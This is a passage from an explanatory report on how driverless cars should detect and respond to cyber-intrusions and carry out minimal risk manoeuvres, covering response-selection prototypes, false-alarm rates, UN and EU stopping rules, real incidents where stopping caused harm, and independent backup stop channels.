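REACT then selects candidates from 33 generic responses. If a unit has stopped responding, for instance, the car could use another source of the same information, restart the unit or enter a safe mode with reduced functions. Fourteen responses suit any outcome, including isolating a unit, warning the other units and taking no action. None of the 33 is specifically a roadside stop, though safe mode comes closest.

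The next step is to score the intrusion's impact on safety (S), finance (F), operation (O) and privacy (P), each as 0, 1, 10 or 100. Hamad and colleagues added an environment term (E), because the same intrusion can be harmless in a parked car and deadly on a motorway. Each score has an adjustable weight:

Impact = w_S·S + w_F·F + w_O·O + w_P·P + w_E·E

In the prototype, E depends only on speed. It is 100 at 75 km/h or more, 10 from 50 to 75, 1 from 30 to 50, and 0 below 30. The reference car would therefore start with the maximum of 100.

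Each response has a benefit score, which uses the same four categories without the environment term, and a cost, which reflects how much the response would reduce the car's availability and performance. Hamad and colleagues compared three ways of choosing a response. They preferred choosing the one with the highest benefit, provided that its cost is lower than the intrusion's impact. Choosing the lowest-cost response kept selecting the same one, while a simpler weighted ranking sometimes picked a response whose cost exceeded the attack's impact.

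REACT next checks whether the chosen response is possible, since the car can't switch to a backup sensor it doesn't have. If it isn't, REACT tries another, and "no action" is always available as a last resort. After the response, the detector checks the car again. If the attack continues, REACT lowers the benefit scores of the failed response, usually to a tenth, and chooses again. If the response worked, REACT varies the weights at random by up to 20 per cent, because an attacker could exploit a car that always reacts the same way.

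Hamad and colleagues ran the prototype on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, in two scenarios. In one, a manipulated image fooled the front camera of a car travelling at 70 km/h on a rural road and disturbed its acceleration control. In the other, the entertainment system of a stationary car leaked information that could help an intruder reach more important units. Even the slowest method took only 30 milliseconds on average to choose a response.

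With the preferred method, REACT chose safe mode in all five repetitions of the camera attack. Random variation did not change the choice because safe mode scored far above the alternatives. An intruder who discovered this might be able to put the car into safe mode at will. Changing the environment term by raising the speed from 0 to 100 km/h increased the impact score from 200 to 300 in the camera scenario and from 120 to 220 in the entertainment scenario, but each method chose the same response at every speed.

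The tests therefore show that a small computer can choose a response quickly, but they don't show whether the choice is a good one. Hamad and colleagues assumed that the detector's false alarms needed no further handling, and they did not carry out the responses in a real car. They also placed REACT in the central gateway, where it can monitor the whole car, but this makes it a single point of failure, and a remote intruder may well have come through the same gateway.

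### What a delay costs

At 110 km/h the reference car travels 0.9 metres in 0.03 seconds, which is both the detection time in the model-car test and REACT's average selection time. In one second it travels 31 metres. If it waits 10 seconds for a remote human to examine the alarm, it travels 306 metres.

How quickly the car must respond to an alarm depends on what the intruder can do in the meantime. If a false steering command accelerates the car sideways at 3 metres per second squared, the car moves about a millimetre in 0.03 seconds but 1.5 metres in one second, enough to put part of it in the next lane. The car must therefore respond to a steering alarm automatically, within a fraction of a second. An alarm about the entertainment system can probably wait for a person, as long as the car can block that system's messages until then.

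### False alarms

A detector might raise one false alarm in every 10,000 hours of driving, which is more than a year of driving day and night. A fleet of 3,000 cars, each driving 10 hours a day, would drive 30,000 hours daily. If every alarm stopped a car, the fleet would make three needless stops a day on average, and some of them might be in live lanes.

Now assume that a real intrusion happens once in 10 million hours. This fleet would have about one a year. Over the same 10 million hours the detector would raise 1,000 false alarms, so even if it never missed an intrusion, the share of genuine alarms would be:

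1 ÷ (1 + 1,000) ≈ 0.001, or about one in 1,000

The intrusion rate is an assumption, because too few real attacks are on record to give a reliable figure. But unless intrusions are far more common than assumed, most alarms will be false.

Even when most alarms are false, stopping can be the right response, depending partly on where the car could stop. If one alarm in 1,000 is genuine, stopping makes sense when driving on with an intruder would do more than about 1,000 times as much harm as a needless stop. That might well be true if an exit is close and the car can leave the motorway safely. It is much less clear if the car can only stop in the middle lane at night.

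A second check would raise the share of alarms that are genuine. Suppose the car acts only when a message alarm coincides with a mismatch between commanded and measured motion, and one in 1,000 false message alarms coincides with such a mismatch. False alarms then fall to one in 10 million hours, and about half of the remaining alarms are genuine. However, the car takes longer to decide and misses any attack that only one of the checks can detect. The calculation fails if a single fault, such as a bad wheel-speed sensor, triggers both checks.

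Attacks on a fleet may also come in bursts. If 200 cars raise the same alarm within a minute, coincidence is very unlikely, though the cause could be a faulty software update rather than an attack. In either case, stopping all 200 at once could block the roads.

### Alarms set off on purpose

An intruder could also fake an attack to make the car stop. Hossain and Moriano's subtle changes rarely produced false alarms, but an intruder who wants to trigger an alarm can send obviously malicious messages.

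The usual answer is for the car to grade its responses and stop only as a last resort. Imrell, Miotto and colleagues (2026), in *RobResilience*, programmed this kind of decision for a simulated robot. Their program starts with a list of the devices that the detector has flagged as compromised. If the robot's task doesn't strictly need any of them and overall performance is still good enough, the robot carries on. Otherwise the program looks for a remedy, such as isolating a device or giving its work to another. The robot goes into a safe state or halts only if no remedy would be enough.

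This approach would make an imitation attack on the motorway car's entertainment system much less useful, because the car would isolate that system and keep driving. If its lidar readings looked suspicious, the car could switch to a backup, slow down and leave at the next exit. To force an immediate stop, the intruder would have to interfere convincingly with something the car can't drive without, such as the brakes. An intruder who can do that has probably reached the driving network, so stopping may be the right decision anyway.

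Grading makes it harder for an intruder to force a stop, but they could still do so by triggering a series of smaller alarms. If the car isolates another unit each time, it may eventually have too little left to drive safely. In Imrell and colleagues' framework, several minor losses together can push performance below the acceptable level.

Their framework also requires less evidence to detect an intrusion on essential devices than on others. This helps catch attacks on the brakes early, but it probably causes more false alarms about the parts whose loss would justify a stop. In eight simulated attacks, the program behaved as its definitions required, which shows that the logic works as intended but doesn't show where a car's thresholds should be set.

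### What the rules require

The main international rules on car cybersecurity are in *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), published by the UN Economic Commission for Europe. According to *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, guidance from the Vehicle Certification Agency, the British approval authority, the rules applied to ordinary cars in the EU from July 2022 for new vehicle types and July 2024 for existing types.

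Manufacturers must have processes to monitor for, detect and respond to attacks. Monitoring must be continual and include cars already on the road. When a threat needs a response, manufacturers must deal with it "within a reasonable timeframe". They must report the results to the authority at least once a year. Each vehicle type must also have measures to detect and prevent attacks, and must provide data that investigators can analyse afterwards.

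An annex to the regulation lists threats and countermeasures. Measures to detect and recover from flooding attacks "shall be employed", but measures to detect malicious messages on internal networks such as CAN only "should be considered". Manufacturers still have a general duty to detect attacks, but the regulation sets no maximum detection time or false-alarm rate and doesn't specify when a hacked car should stop. The approval authority examines documents and tests a sample of the security measures.

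The Vehicle Certification Agency notes that these requirements correspond closely to ISO/SAE 21434, the industry's cybersecurity standard. The standard includes systematic threat analysis during design. Hamad and colleagues write that, for cars in use, it requires the manufacturer to have an incident response process that shares information about weaknesses and provides remedies such as software updates. Like the regulation, the standard mainly governs what the company does over days or weeks, so the manufacturer has to decide what the car does in the first second.

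The regulation also has a gap over fleet operators, according to a British presentation of April 2026 listed by GlobalAutoRegs. Manufacturers must manage risks from their suppliers, but an operator is a customer. If intruders attacked the operator, its systems could send unauthorised requests to the cars, such as an order for the motorway car to stop. The regulation doesn't define how to manage that risk, and the United Kingdom proposed covering it in the annex.

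## Minimal risk manoeuvres and where they leave the car

If the motorway car rates an alarm as serious enough, it begins a minimal risk manoeuvre. The manoeuvre has to bring the car from 110 km/h in the middle lane to a standstill, with traffic on both sides and nobody aboard who can drive.

### From the trigger to the parking brake

The most detailed rules are in *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers Level 3 systems that drive a car on motorways at up to 130 km/h. The regulation assumes that someone is in the driver's seat, but most of the steps apply to the motorway car too.

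A Level 3 car usually starts a minimal risk manoeuvre because the driver hasn't responded to a request to take over. The system must strengthen the warning within 4 seconds of the first request, and may start the manoeuvre after 10 seconds. After a severe failure, it may start the manoeuvre immediately. The manufacturer must declare which failures allow an immediate start, and could presumably include a detected intrusion.

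The motorway car has no driver who could take over. Under the European Commission's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles, it must start a minimal risk manoeuvre when a failure prevents it from driving or when it reaches the limits of the conditions its makers designed it for. Passengers must also have a way to request a stop, so the two people in the motorway car could trigger the manoeuvre if they noticed something wrong.

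The driving system then chooses where to stop. Examples in United Nations Regulation No. 157 include the hard shoulder, an emergency lane, the ground beside the road, the slowest lane and the car's own lane. The system must choose the place that reduces risk the most in the circumstances, including the traffic, the weather and the failure. If the system can't change lanes, the car stops in its own lane.

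During a minimal risk manoeuvre, the system must aim to brake at no more than 4.0 metres per second squared, which would stop the reference car in 7.6 seconds. Regulation No. 157 permits harder braking very briefly, for instance to jolt the driver to attention, and after a severe failure. If a collision is imminent, the system may switch to a separate emergency manoeuvre and brake as hard as it can.

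The hazard lights come on when the manoeuvre starts. During a lane change the car uses its direction indicator instead, then puts the hazard lights back on. The EU rules also require the car to tell its passengers what it is about to do.

At the end of the manoeuvre, a Level 3 system switches itself off. The hazard lights stay on, and the car must not move again until a person makes it. The proposed UN guidance described earlier also calls for the parking brake to be on. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium recommended in 2019 that whatever holds the car still should not depend on electrical power. A typical electric parking brake meets this condition because it needs current only to clamp or release the wheels, not to keep them clamped. When the car may move again is a separate problem, closely tied to remote commands.

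### Four places to stop

The motorway car could stop in its own lane, on the hard shoulder, beyond the next exit or in a parking space. Reaching each place takes more sensing, steering and time than reaching the one before. The times below are estimates for the reference car, assuming 3.5-metre lanes, braking at 4 metres per second squared and an exit 5 km away.

| Stopping place | What the car must sense | Steering | Time to stop |
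|---|---|---|---|
| Own lane | The lane ahead | Enough to stay in the lane | About 8 seconds |
| Hard shoulder | Also the traffic beside and behind, and a clear stretch of shoulder | Two lane changes | About 22 seconds |
| Beyond the next exit | Also the slip road and the traffic on it | Lane changes and a bend | About 4 minutes at 80 km/h |
| Parking space | Also junctions, pedestrians and the size of the space | Full steering, including tight turns | Several minutes more |

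The two lane changes take up most of the time needed to reach the shoulder. United Nations Regulation No. 157 normally requires the car to wait 3 seconds before the first one, presumably so that drivers behind can notice the hazard lights. The car may start sooner if the shoulder is about to end, if a failure requires it, or if the lane change would be no riskier than an ordinary one. It must also aim to keep its sideways acceleration to 1 metre per second squared or less, so crossing one lane takes about 3.7 seconds. With 2 seconds of signalling before each change, the car reaches the shoulder after about 14 seconds. If it keeps its speed until then, it travels 440 metres before braking.

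The traffic behind must also leave room. Regulation No. 157 limits how hard an approaching driver should have to brake, which amounts to a minimum gap:

Gap = Δv × B + Δv² ÷ (2 × A) + v × C

Here *v* is the car's speed and Δv is how much faster the approaching vehicle is travelling. B is the time before the approaching driver brakes, A is the deceleration once they do, and C is the time gap that must remain between the two vehicles. For an ordinary lane change, A is 3.0 metres per second squared and C is 1 second. For a minimal risk manoeuvre towards a slower lane or the shoulder, A is 3.7 metres per second squared and C is 0.5 seconds. In both cases B is 0.4 seconds if the car has had a full view of the approaching vehicle for at least a second.

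Suppose the motorway car has slowed to 80 km/h and a van is approaching at 110 km/h in the lane the car needs to enter. An ordinary lane change would require a gap of about 37 metres, but a minimal risk manoeuvre requires only 24. The rules let a car in trouble move into a smaller gap than usual, but the driver behind has to brake harder.

If the sensors detect no vehicle behind, the system must assume that one is just beyond their range. In an ordinary traffic lane, it must assume that this vehicle is travelling 30 km/h over the speed limit, capped at a speed of 160 km/h. With a limit of 110 km/h, the motorway car would need a rear sensor range of 28 metres to change lanes at its original speed, but 55 metres if it had already slowed to 80 km/h. Braking before changing lanes can therefore make the shoulder harder to reach.

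The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium divides stops into parking outside the traffic lanes and stopping in the car's path. It prefers parking as long as the car can still steer, brake, accelerate and see well enough. It accepts a stop in the car's path when, for instance, an axle breaks, several redundant sensors give conflicting readings, or a swarm of insects blinds them simultaneously. It also accepts one in a cyberattack for which the car has no known countermeasure.

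Choosing where to stop means weighing the danger of driving to a place against the danger of standing there. Suppose a recovery vehicle would take 20 minutes to arrive. Reaching the shoulder takes 14 seconds longer than stopping in the lane, but avoids 1,200 seconds of standing in live traffic. The shoulder is better unless each extra second of driving adds more than about 80 times as much risk as a second of standing in the lane instead of on the shoulder.

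After an ordinary sensor failure, driving for another 14 seconds is very unlikely to be that dangerous. This is much less certain when an intruder may be about to take over the steering. Driving to the exit takes nearly four minutes, so the corresponding figure for the exit is only about 5. An intrusion that might spread is therefore a strong reason to stop on the shoulder rather than drive to the exit, and sometimes to stop in the lane rather than on the shoulder.

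### How a planner chooses

Svensson, Masson and colleagues (2018) point out in *Safe Stop Trajectory Planning for Highly Automated Vehicles* that a safe stop, unlike an ordinary trip, has no specific destination. The car only has to stop somewhere, preferably outside the lanes in use.

Svensson and colleagues express this as an optimal control problem, which means finding the steering and braking that give the lowest total cost within certain limits. Dynamic programming can solve it by dividing the manoeuvre into small steps and working out the lowest-cost way onwards from each state the car could be in. This takes too long for a moving car, so they present the problem as a benchmark for comparing faster methods.

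The result depends heavily on how the planner measures cost. *Risk-based path planning for autonomous vehicles* (2022) gives a simple example, although it concerns driving in general and not safe stops in particular. Its planner has a map that assigns a risk to every position (x, y), and it minimises this quantity from the start of the path to the end:

J₁ = ∫ (v(t) × risk(x(t), y(t)))² dt

At each moment the planner multiplies the car's speed by the risk at its position, squares the result and adds it to the total. The planner includes speed because faster impacts are more severe. If the car halves its speed where the risk is constant, each second there adds a quarter as much to the total.

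The planner can consider only paths that the car could actually follow. They must start from its current state, obey the equations for how it moves, and stay within its limits on acceleration and steering angle. Several paths may share the lowest possible cost, J₁*. The planner therefore solves a second problem, finding the path that needs the least steering effort among those that satisfy:

J₁ ≤ J₁* + ε

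The small allowance ε lets the planner accept slightly more risk in return for smoother steering.

Used alone, this cost function would be a poor guide for a safe stop, because a stationary car has a speed of zero and so adds nothing to the cost wherever it stands. Suppose every point in the traffic lanes has the same risk and the shoulder has none. Braking at once in the middle lane would still have less than a fifth of the cost of driving at 110 km/h for 14 seconds to reach the shoulder, so the planner would always stop in the middle lane.

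One remedy is to add a cost for the final position:

J = J₁ + W × risk at the stopping place

The weight W should reflect how long the car will stand where it stops and how much traffic will pass it. If W is too low, the car stops in its lane over a minor difficulty, and if it is too high, the car keeps driving with a serious fault while it looks for somewhere better. Engineers have to set this balance in advance, and they can't use a formula to decide how much risk to other road users is worth accepting for the passengers' sake.

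Later work has looked for ways to plan a stop quickly enough for use on the road. One approach generates a set of possible paths, then searches for a suitable speed along them. *Computing Safe Stop Trajectories for Autonomous Driving Utilizing Clustering and Parametric Optimization* instead combines clustering, which groups similar items, with parametric optimization, which studies how the best solution changes when conditions change.

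The car also needs something to decide when the safe-stop planner takes over. *Design and Formal Verification of a Safe Stop Supervisor* (Krook, Svensson and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that switches between the normal planners and the safe-stop planner, for example after a system failure. The researchers formally verified the design, meaning they proved mathematically that it meets a written set of requirements. Such a proof can cover every situation in the model, whereas road tests can only sample them, but it doesn't establish that the model describes a hacked car.

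### The rules for driverless cars

The European Commission's 2022 rules are shorter than Regulation No. 157 on this subject and leave more to the manufacturer. The car must slow to a standstill in the "safest possible place", taking account of the traffic and the road. It must again aim to decelerate at no more than 4.0 metres per second squared, except after a severe failure of the driving system or the vehicle. The rules make no exception for a warning jolt, since there is no driver to rouse. If the brakes or steering are damaged, the driving system must plan around what still works.

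The European Commission left these requirements unchanged in its 2026 amendment, but it added rules for cars that park themselves at up to 30 km/h. Such a car must go straight to its stopped state if it detects damage or misuse. A brief positioning error that only makes the car appear to have left its permitted area is not a reason for such a stop, and the car may continue as soon as it has confirmed its position. A similar rule on the road would make it harder to strand a car with a momentary false GPS signal.

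The United Nations' vehicle forum adopted two wider sets of rules at its 22–26 June 2026 session. Draft Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicles under a 1958 UN agreement, as EU members do. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is the parallel text under a 1998 agreement that also suits countries with other systems, such as the United States. According to UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), both rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring on the road than on fixed tests with pass marks. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough.

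The figure of 4 metres per second squared also appears in the global regulation. GlobalAutoRegs lists a May 2026 amendment that puts it in an annex table, next to a reference to falling back to a mitigated risk condition. An earlier draft calls it a deceleration threshold, so it may serve a different purpose from the braking limit in Regulation No. 157.

Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations sent the treaty notice to governments on 30 July 2026, and they have six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of the countries in the agreement do so, the regulation will count as adopted and take effect on the same day, at the end of January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* had reported in June that the rules should take effect in roughly a month.

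China has its own mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems. GlobalAutoRegs reports that it was published on 30 July 2026 and will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later. Under the standard, a Level 3 system must be able to change lanes during a minimal risk manoeuvre.

The new UN rules specify when a car must stop, but not how or where. In April 2026, SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) proposed guidance that would require any driving system that leaves its permitted conditions to aim for a safe and legal place to stop. This would apply whether or not a person is available to take over.

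The reporting requirement is weaker still. Manufacturers must report a failure to reach the stopped state, but SAE noted that they don't have to report the unsafe stops mentioned earlier or conflicts with other traffic during the manoeuvre. If the motorway car stopped in the middle lane at night and a lorry had to swerve around it, the manufacturer would not have to report it under this requirement. The authorities would have a poor basis for judging whether planners choose stopping places well.

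The officials drafting the guidance have not yet settled how to handle the choice of stopping place. In July 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, they removed provisions about the chosen location from the guidance on failed stops and agreed to consider later what should happen if the location may have contributed to a collision. In September, Canada proposed requiring the driving system to select a suitable stopped state as well as try to reach one.

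In a paper dated 22 September 2026, the United Kingdom asked more broadly how to define the stopped state, how to assess its risk, when to deactivate the driving features and what duties remain after the car has stopped. It discussed stops caused by collisions, faults, remote termination, leaving the permitted conditions and a person's failure to take over. The paper's summary does not mention an intrusion.

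### When stopping does harm

A collision in October 2023 is the clearest evidence that pulling over can be the wrong choice. A human driver hit a pedestrian, who then came into contact with one of Cruise's driverless cars. The driverless car then tried to pull over and dragged the pedestrian underneath it. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) adds that the full facts did not come out at first.

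Pulling over usually reduces the chance of another crash, because it takes the car out of traffic. In this case the greatest danger was to someone under the car, and staying put would have been far safer. The definitions of a minimal risk condition don't help here, because they concern a stable, stopped car and the risk of a crash.

After an accident, the European Commission's rules require the driving system to aim to stop the car and to perform a minimal risk manoeuvre. A system could follow this by stopping in its lane and then moving to a safer place, without first checking whether anyone was underneath. Dragging a person would clearly defeat the purpose of the rules, which give the highest priority to protecting human life. But the car can give a person priority only if it detects them, and few of its sensors are likely to have a good view of the ground beneath it.

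Tandon and colleagues collected 11 cases involving driverless vehicles, including one delivery robot. In most, a vehicle stopped in a harmful place or at a harmful moment. In Austin, several cars pulled over during severe weather but partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp. The cars had responded to the storm as their makers intended, but a police officer still had to deal with an obstruction. In San Francisco, the transport agency reported that vehicles repeatedly made unplanned stops in traffic lanes, holding up buses and trams.

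In another case in Austin, a driverless car stopped in the road and obstructed an emergency medical vehicle on its way to a shooting in which three people died and 14 went to hospital. Emergency workers had to steer the car out of the way. They could not do that with the motorway car because it has no steering wheel.

The collection can't be used to estimate how often stops cause harm, because Tandon and colleagues selected incidents that had gone wrong and did not count uneventful stops. Several entries rest on brief descriptions in news reports or public hearings, and some describe other failures, such as cars driving through an emergency scene. The cases still show that a car can endanger people after it has stopped. It can block an ambulance, for example, and a planner designed only to avoid collisions with its own car doesn't account for that risk.

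Tandon and colleagues argue that driverless cars should recognise people with authority, follow spoken instructions and gestures, and accept guidance from remote staff. This could have helped in Austin. The remedy is less straightforward for a hacked car, because an intruder might imitate or take over each new way of directing it once stopped. The car would need to verify a police officer's instruction as carefully as a command from its own operations centre.

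### If the planner itself is unsound

The manoeuvre depends throughout on sound planning software. After an ordinary fault, it is often reasonable to assume the software is sound. If a radar fails, the planner can usually detect the loss and choose a stopping place the car can reach without that radar. After an intrusion, however, the plan may be wrong even though every part appears to work.

How reliable the plan is depends on what the intruder has reached. If they control only the entertainment system and the gateway still blocks its messages, the planner can work normally and the car should probably leave the motorway. If they have falsified a camera picture, radar and lidar may still show whether the lane ahead is clear, but it may be harder to confirm that the shoulder is empty. Stopping in the lane then becomes more attractive because it relies on fewer readings and takes about a third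 of the time, although it leaves the car in a more dangerous place.

An intruder who controls the driving computer can choose where the car stops. They could leave it in a tunnel, direct it towards a parked van or keep its hazard lights off. They might not need to replace the planner, because changing the risk map or the weight W could make it choose a dangerous place even though its calculations were correct. The limit of 4 metres per second squared would not help if the only software enforcing it ran on the same computer.

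The supervisor designed by Krook and colleagues has a similar weakness. Their proof applies only to the program they designed, so the guarantee is lost if an intruder replaces that program. Even the original program could fail to act if the intruder suppressed the signal that should trigger the stop, because it is required to keep the normal planners running when nothing appears to be wrong.

The European Commission's definition of a fault fits an attack poorly, so it is unclear whether an intrusion would count as a severe failure and permit harder braking. On unauthorised access, the rules refer to UN Regulation No. 155, which doesn't specify when or how a hacked car should stop.

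The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium considered cyberattacks, but its advice is hard to follow. If the car can't counter an attack, the consortium treats the driving system as incapacitated and calls for a controlled stop in the car's path. It also recommends that the system's own sensing and control remain available for such a stop. If an intruder has taken over that system, the car needs another way to brake and stay in its lane.

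## A way of stopping that the intruder cannot reach

A second way to brake helps only if the intruder has not reached it too. Because an intruder needs only one weak part, at least one complete stop channel must share no exploitable part with the driving system it may have to overrule. For example, a second computer adds little protection if its commands pass through a gateway that the intruder controls.

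Such a channel needs:

- its own computer, running software that the driving computer cannot change
- enough sensing for the kind of stop it performs, which may be as little as wheel speed and steering angle
- a path to the brakes and steering that avoids every unit with an outside connection
- its own power supply, which can be small because the reference car stops in 7.6 seconds at 4 metres per second squared
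- priority over the driving computer, so that the intruder can't cancel the stop

*The safety analysis of the in-vehicle control systems* (Piątek, 2024) attributes the Jeep takeover partly to insufficient isolation and argues that analysing safety and security separately creates new hazards. For example, safety engineers might count two brake controllers as independent because they are wired separately, while security engineers know that both install updates from the same server.

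### Keeping the intruder's messages out

The gateway can block every message from the entertainment or cellular unit to the stop channel. A stricter design lets the channel send reports out but receive nothing from the rest of the car. To get past the gateway, an intruder must reprogram it, as researchers did in the Jeep and the Model S, or find a permitted message that triggers a flaw in the unit receiving it. The intruder can instead take over a unit on the protected side, such as the driving computer.

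Waymo's *Cybersecurity* describes a similar separation in the company's driverless cars. Waymo designs the steering, the brakes and the computers that control the car's movement to be isolated from outside communication, and the cars can drive safely without a constant wireless connection. The separation can hardly be total, though, because a driverless taxi still has to receive destinations and new software.

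Behind the gateway, control units can authenticate their messages. The sender uses a secret key to calculate a short code from the message and a counter, and attaches the code. The receiver, which has the same key, repeats the calculation and ignores the message if the codes differ. The counter prevents an intruder from replaying a recorded brake command.

A message on an original CAN bus carries at most 8 bytes of data, so the code has to be short. A 24-bit code has about 16.8 million possible values. An intruder sending 1,000 guesses a second would need more than two hours on average to guess correctly. A receiver that raised an alarm after a few wrong codes would expose the attempt at once.

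Instead of guessing, an intruder can steal the key or take over a unit that holds it. If every unit uses the same key, the intruder only needs to take over the weakest one, so the stop channel needs a key that the driving computer doesn't have. Authentication also doesn't keep a network available. If an intruder might flood the shared line, the stop channel needs its own line.

Secure start-up protects the software by checking it when a control unit powers up. A small program in permanent memory checks the signature of the next program before running it, and that program checks the one after. To get a changed program past these checks, an intruder needs the manufacturer's signing key or a flaw in the checking code. But the checks happen only at power-up, so they don't stop someone who exploits a flaw while the car is moving. Restarting the unit would remove a malicious program that exists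 only in working memory, but the reference car travels 31 metres for every second the restart takes.

### A simple checker for a complex driver

These barriers may fail, so the car also needs a way to supervise a driving computer that an intruder already controls. Engineers often use the simplex pattern, which *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) divides into three parts. A high-performance controller normally drives but is not guaranteed to be safe. A safe controller is simple but can do much less. A monitor selects which one is in control.

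The safe controller may have only one manoeuvre. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of an aircraft system that avoids hitting the ground with a predefined roll and pull. The equivalent for the motorway car would be to brake in its lane. The monitor could hand control to the safe controller as soon as there was barely enough room left to stop:

Free distance ahead < v × t + v² ÷ (2 × a)

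Here *v* is the car's speed, *t* is the time the switch takes and *a* is the safe controller's braking rate. If the car is travelling at 110 km/h, the switch takes half a second and the safe controller brakes at 4 metres per second squared, the monitor would act 132 metres before a stationary obstacle. The rule works the same way whether a software bug or an intruder is driving the car towards the obstacle.

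This makes the pattern useful against attacks as well as faults. *S3A* (2012) applies it to malicious software in the complex controller, building on an earlier design that puts the monitor and the safe controller on a separate chip. The monitor checks the computer's state as well as the machine's motion, so it may detect an intrusion before the machine moves dangerously. However, *S3A* relies on trusted engineers to carry out updates and does not allow remote ones. If a fleet operator could update the monitor over the air, so could an intruder who had taken over the update server.

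*A Timing-Based Framework for Designing Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems under Safety Constraint* (2022) tested the pattern in a simulation of one vehicle following another, with a fault or an attack affecting the rear vehicle. When the gap fell below a set limit, the safe controller took over, slowed the rear vehicle and widened the gap. The simulation shows that a timely switch can prevent a collision, but it assumed that the safe controller was provably correct, so it does not show that the controller would survive an attack.

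To defeat a simplex design, an intruder must deceive the monitor, change its limits or take over the safe controller. The monitor is easiest to deceive if it uses the driving computer's picture of the road, so it needs at least one distance sensor of its own. Some newer designs connect the complex side and the safe side more closely. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes a design in which learned software and a safety system cooperate to recognise the car's surroundings. It also cites an earlier design in which limited communication between the two sides reduced needless switches to the safe controller. Fewer needless stops would be welcome, but any data that the safe side accepts from the complex side gives an intruder a possible way in.

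### Whose commands the brakes obey

A switch in the car has to choose between the driving computer and the stop channel. *A Formally Verified Fail-Operational Safety Concept for Automated Driving* (Fu, Groote and colleagues, 2020) proposes the drastic step of cutting power to the main vehicle-control computer if it fails, so that it can't send stray commands. A separate safety controller with its own sensors and network cuts the power, then pulls the car over or stops it in its lane.

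Cutting the power should work against an intruder too, because a computer without power can't send commands to the brakes. But Fu and colleagues designed the system to handle faults, and the two computers monitor each other. If the safety controller fails, the main computer keeps control and, after a further fault, brakes the car without using any sensors. An intruder in the main computer could falsely report that the safety controller had failed. The brakes must therefore keep responding to the safety controller even when the main computer reports that the safety controller has failed.

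Fu and colleagues tested the switching logic by injecting faults into a mathematical model of it. After more than ten days of computation, their software found a deadlock, a state from which the system could not continue. Reports about a faulty safety sensor had filled the main network while the main computer was waiting to send a command over it. The deadlock had not appeared when the model had room for only one or two waiting messages. Fu's team corrected the logic and verified the final model, which had over a billion states. An intruder might be able to cause a similar deadlock on purpose by flooding the network.

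The proof depends on assumptions that an intruder would try to break. In the model, monitoring detects every fault, the power supply and the secondary network never fail, and only the safety controller, its sensors and the actuators can use that network. The model also includes only combinations of faults that have a fallback. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (2021) explains that a system is fail-safe only for a particular set of fault combinations. One missing combination invalidates the claim for the whole system, and an intruder can search for it.

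Designers can also put the switch in the brake control unit. The European Patent Office's *Safety Stoppage Device and Autonomous Road Vehicle Equipped Therewith* (2021) describes a patented design in which the brake unit monitors the driving computer's signals and, if it detects a fault, brakes to a stop according to a profile stored independently of that computer. Because the brake unit already has the profile, an intruder can't block the stop by flooding the network. However, a false command in the correct format may not register as a fault, and an intruder who reprograms the brake unit defeats both the normal brakes and the backup.

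The simplest switch is a timer that stops the car when commands stop arriving. In the research vehicle *ZeloS* (2025), each drive module stops by itself if it receives no commands from the main computer for longer than a set time, and a separate emergency switch removes the motors' torque. The timer works well if the main computer crashes. But an intruder who controls the computer can keep sending commands on time so that the timer never triggers, or stop sending them when a sudden halt would do the most harm.

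### From a blind stop to a second driving system

Once the stop channel has control, its equipment determines what it can do. A more capable channel can bring the car to a safer place, but it also contains more software for an intruder to attack.

| Backup | Equipment of its own | Response to a new obstacle | Best stopping place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind stop | Brake control and a stored braking force or path | None | Usually the car's own lane |
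| Stop with obstacle sensing | Also a few sensors and a simple planner | Changes speed along the stored path | The end of the stored path |
| Second driving system | Also wide sensing, maps and full planning | Brakes or steers around it | The shoulder or beyond an exit |

In *General Fail-Safe Emergency Stopping for Highly Automated Vehicles*, Beyerer, Doll and colleagues describe a blind stop that needs no electricity once it has begun. They wanted it to work even after a complete electrical failure, such as one caused by lightning or a deliberate electromagnetic pulse. A container of pressurised fluid connects to the brakes through an adjustable valve. While the car is working normally, a planner keeps setting the valve to suit the traffic. If the electronics stop sending a regular signal, a second valve opens and the car brakes at the last setting until it stops.

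*Realtime Global Optimization of a Fail-Safe Emergency Stop Maneuver* (Duerr, Ziehn and colleagues, 2024) explains how the planner chooses a new setting every 0.25 seconds. Each setting is a deceleration between 1 and 9 metres per second squared, chosen as if the electronics will fail before the next update. Gentle braking reduces the risk of a collision from behind, while hard braking may keep the car off a railway crossing. The plan also depends on a lock that holds the steering at its current angle, so that the car follows a constant arc. Beyerer and colleagues had not yet built this lock.

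In 70 braking tests from about 30, 50 and 70 km/h, the cars' stopping positions along the road varied by less than 6 metres for the same speed and valve setting. In 36 other stops from up to 80 km/h, a person held the steering wheel straight, and the cars' sideways position had a standard deviation of 0.96 metres after 90 metres. A car 1.8 metres wide has 0.85 metres to spare on each side of a 3.5-metre lane. If the errors follow a bell curve, more than a third of 90-metre stops would put part of the car over a line. The reference car needs a longer distance, 117 metres, to stop at 4 metres per second squared. The tests also covered a loss of electronics, not hostile commands.

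On a curve, a blind stop is harder still. Suppose the motorway car begins one on a straight section, just before a bend with a radius of 1,000 metres. If its wheels stay straight, it drifts towards the outside of the bend by about:

Sideways error = s² ÷ (2 × R)

Here *s* is the distance travelled into the bend and *R* is the bend's radius. Part of the car crosses the lane line after about 41 metres. By the time the car stops, 117 metres into the bend, it is 6.8 metres off course, or nearly two lane widths. Braking at 9 metres per second squared shortens the stopping distance to 52 metres and reduces the error to 1.3 metres, but part of the car still ends up over the line.

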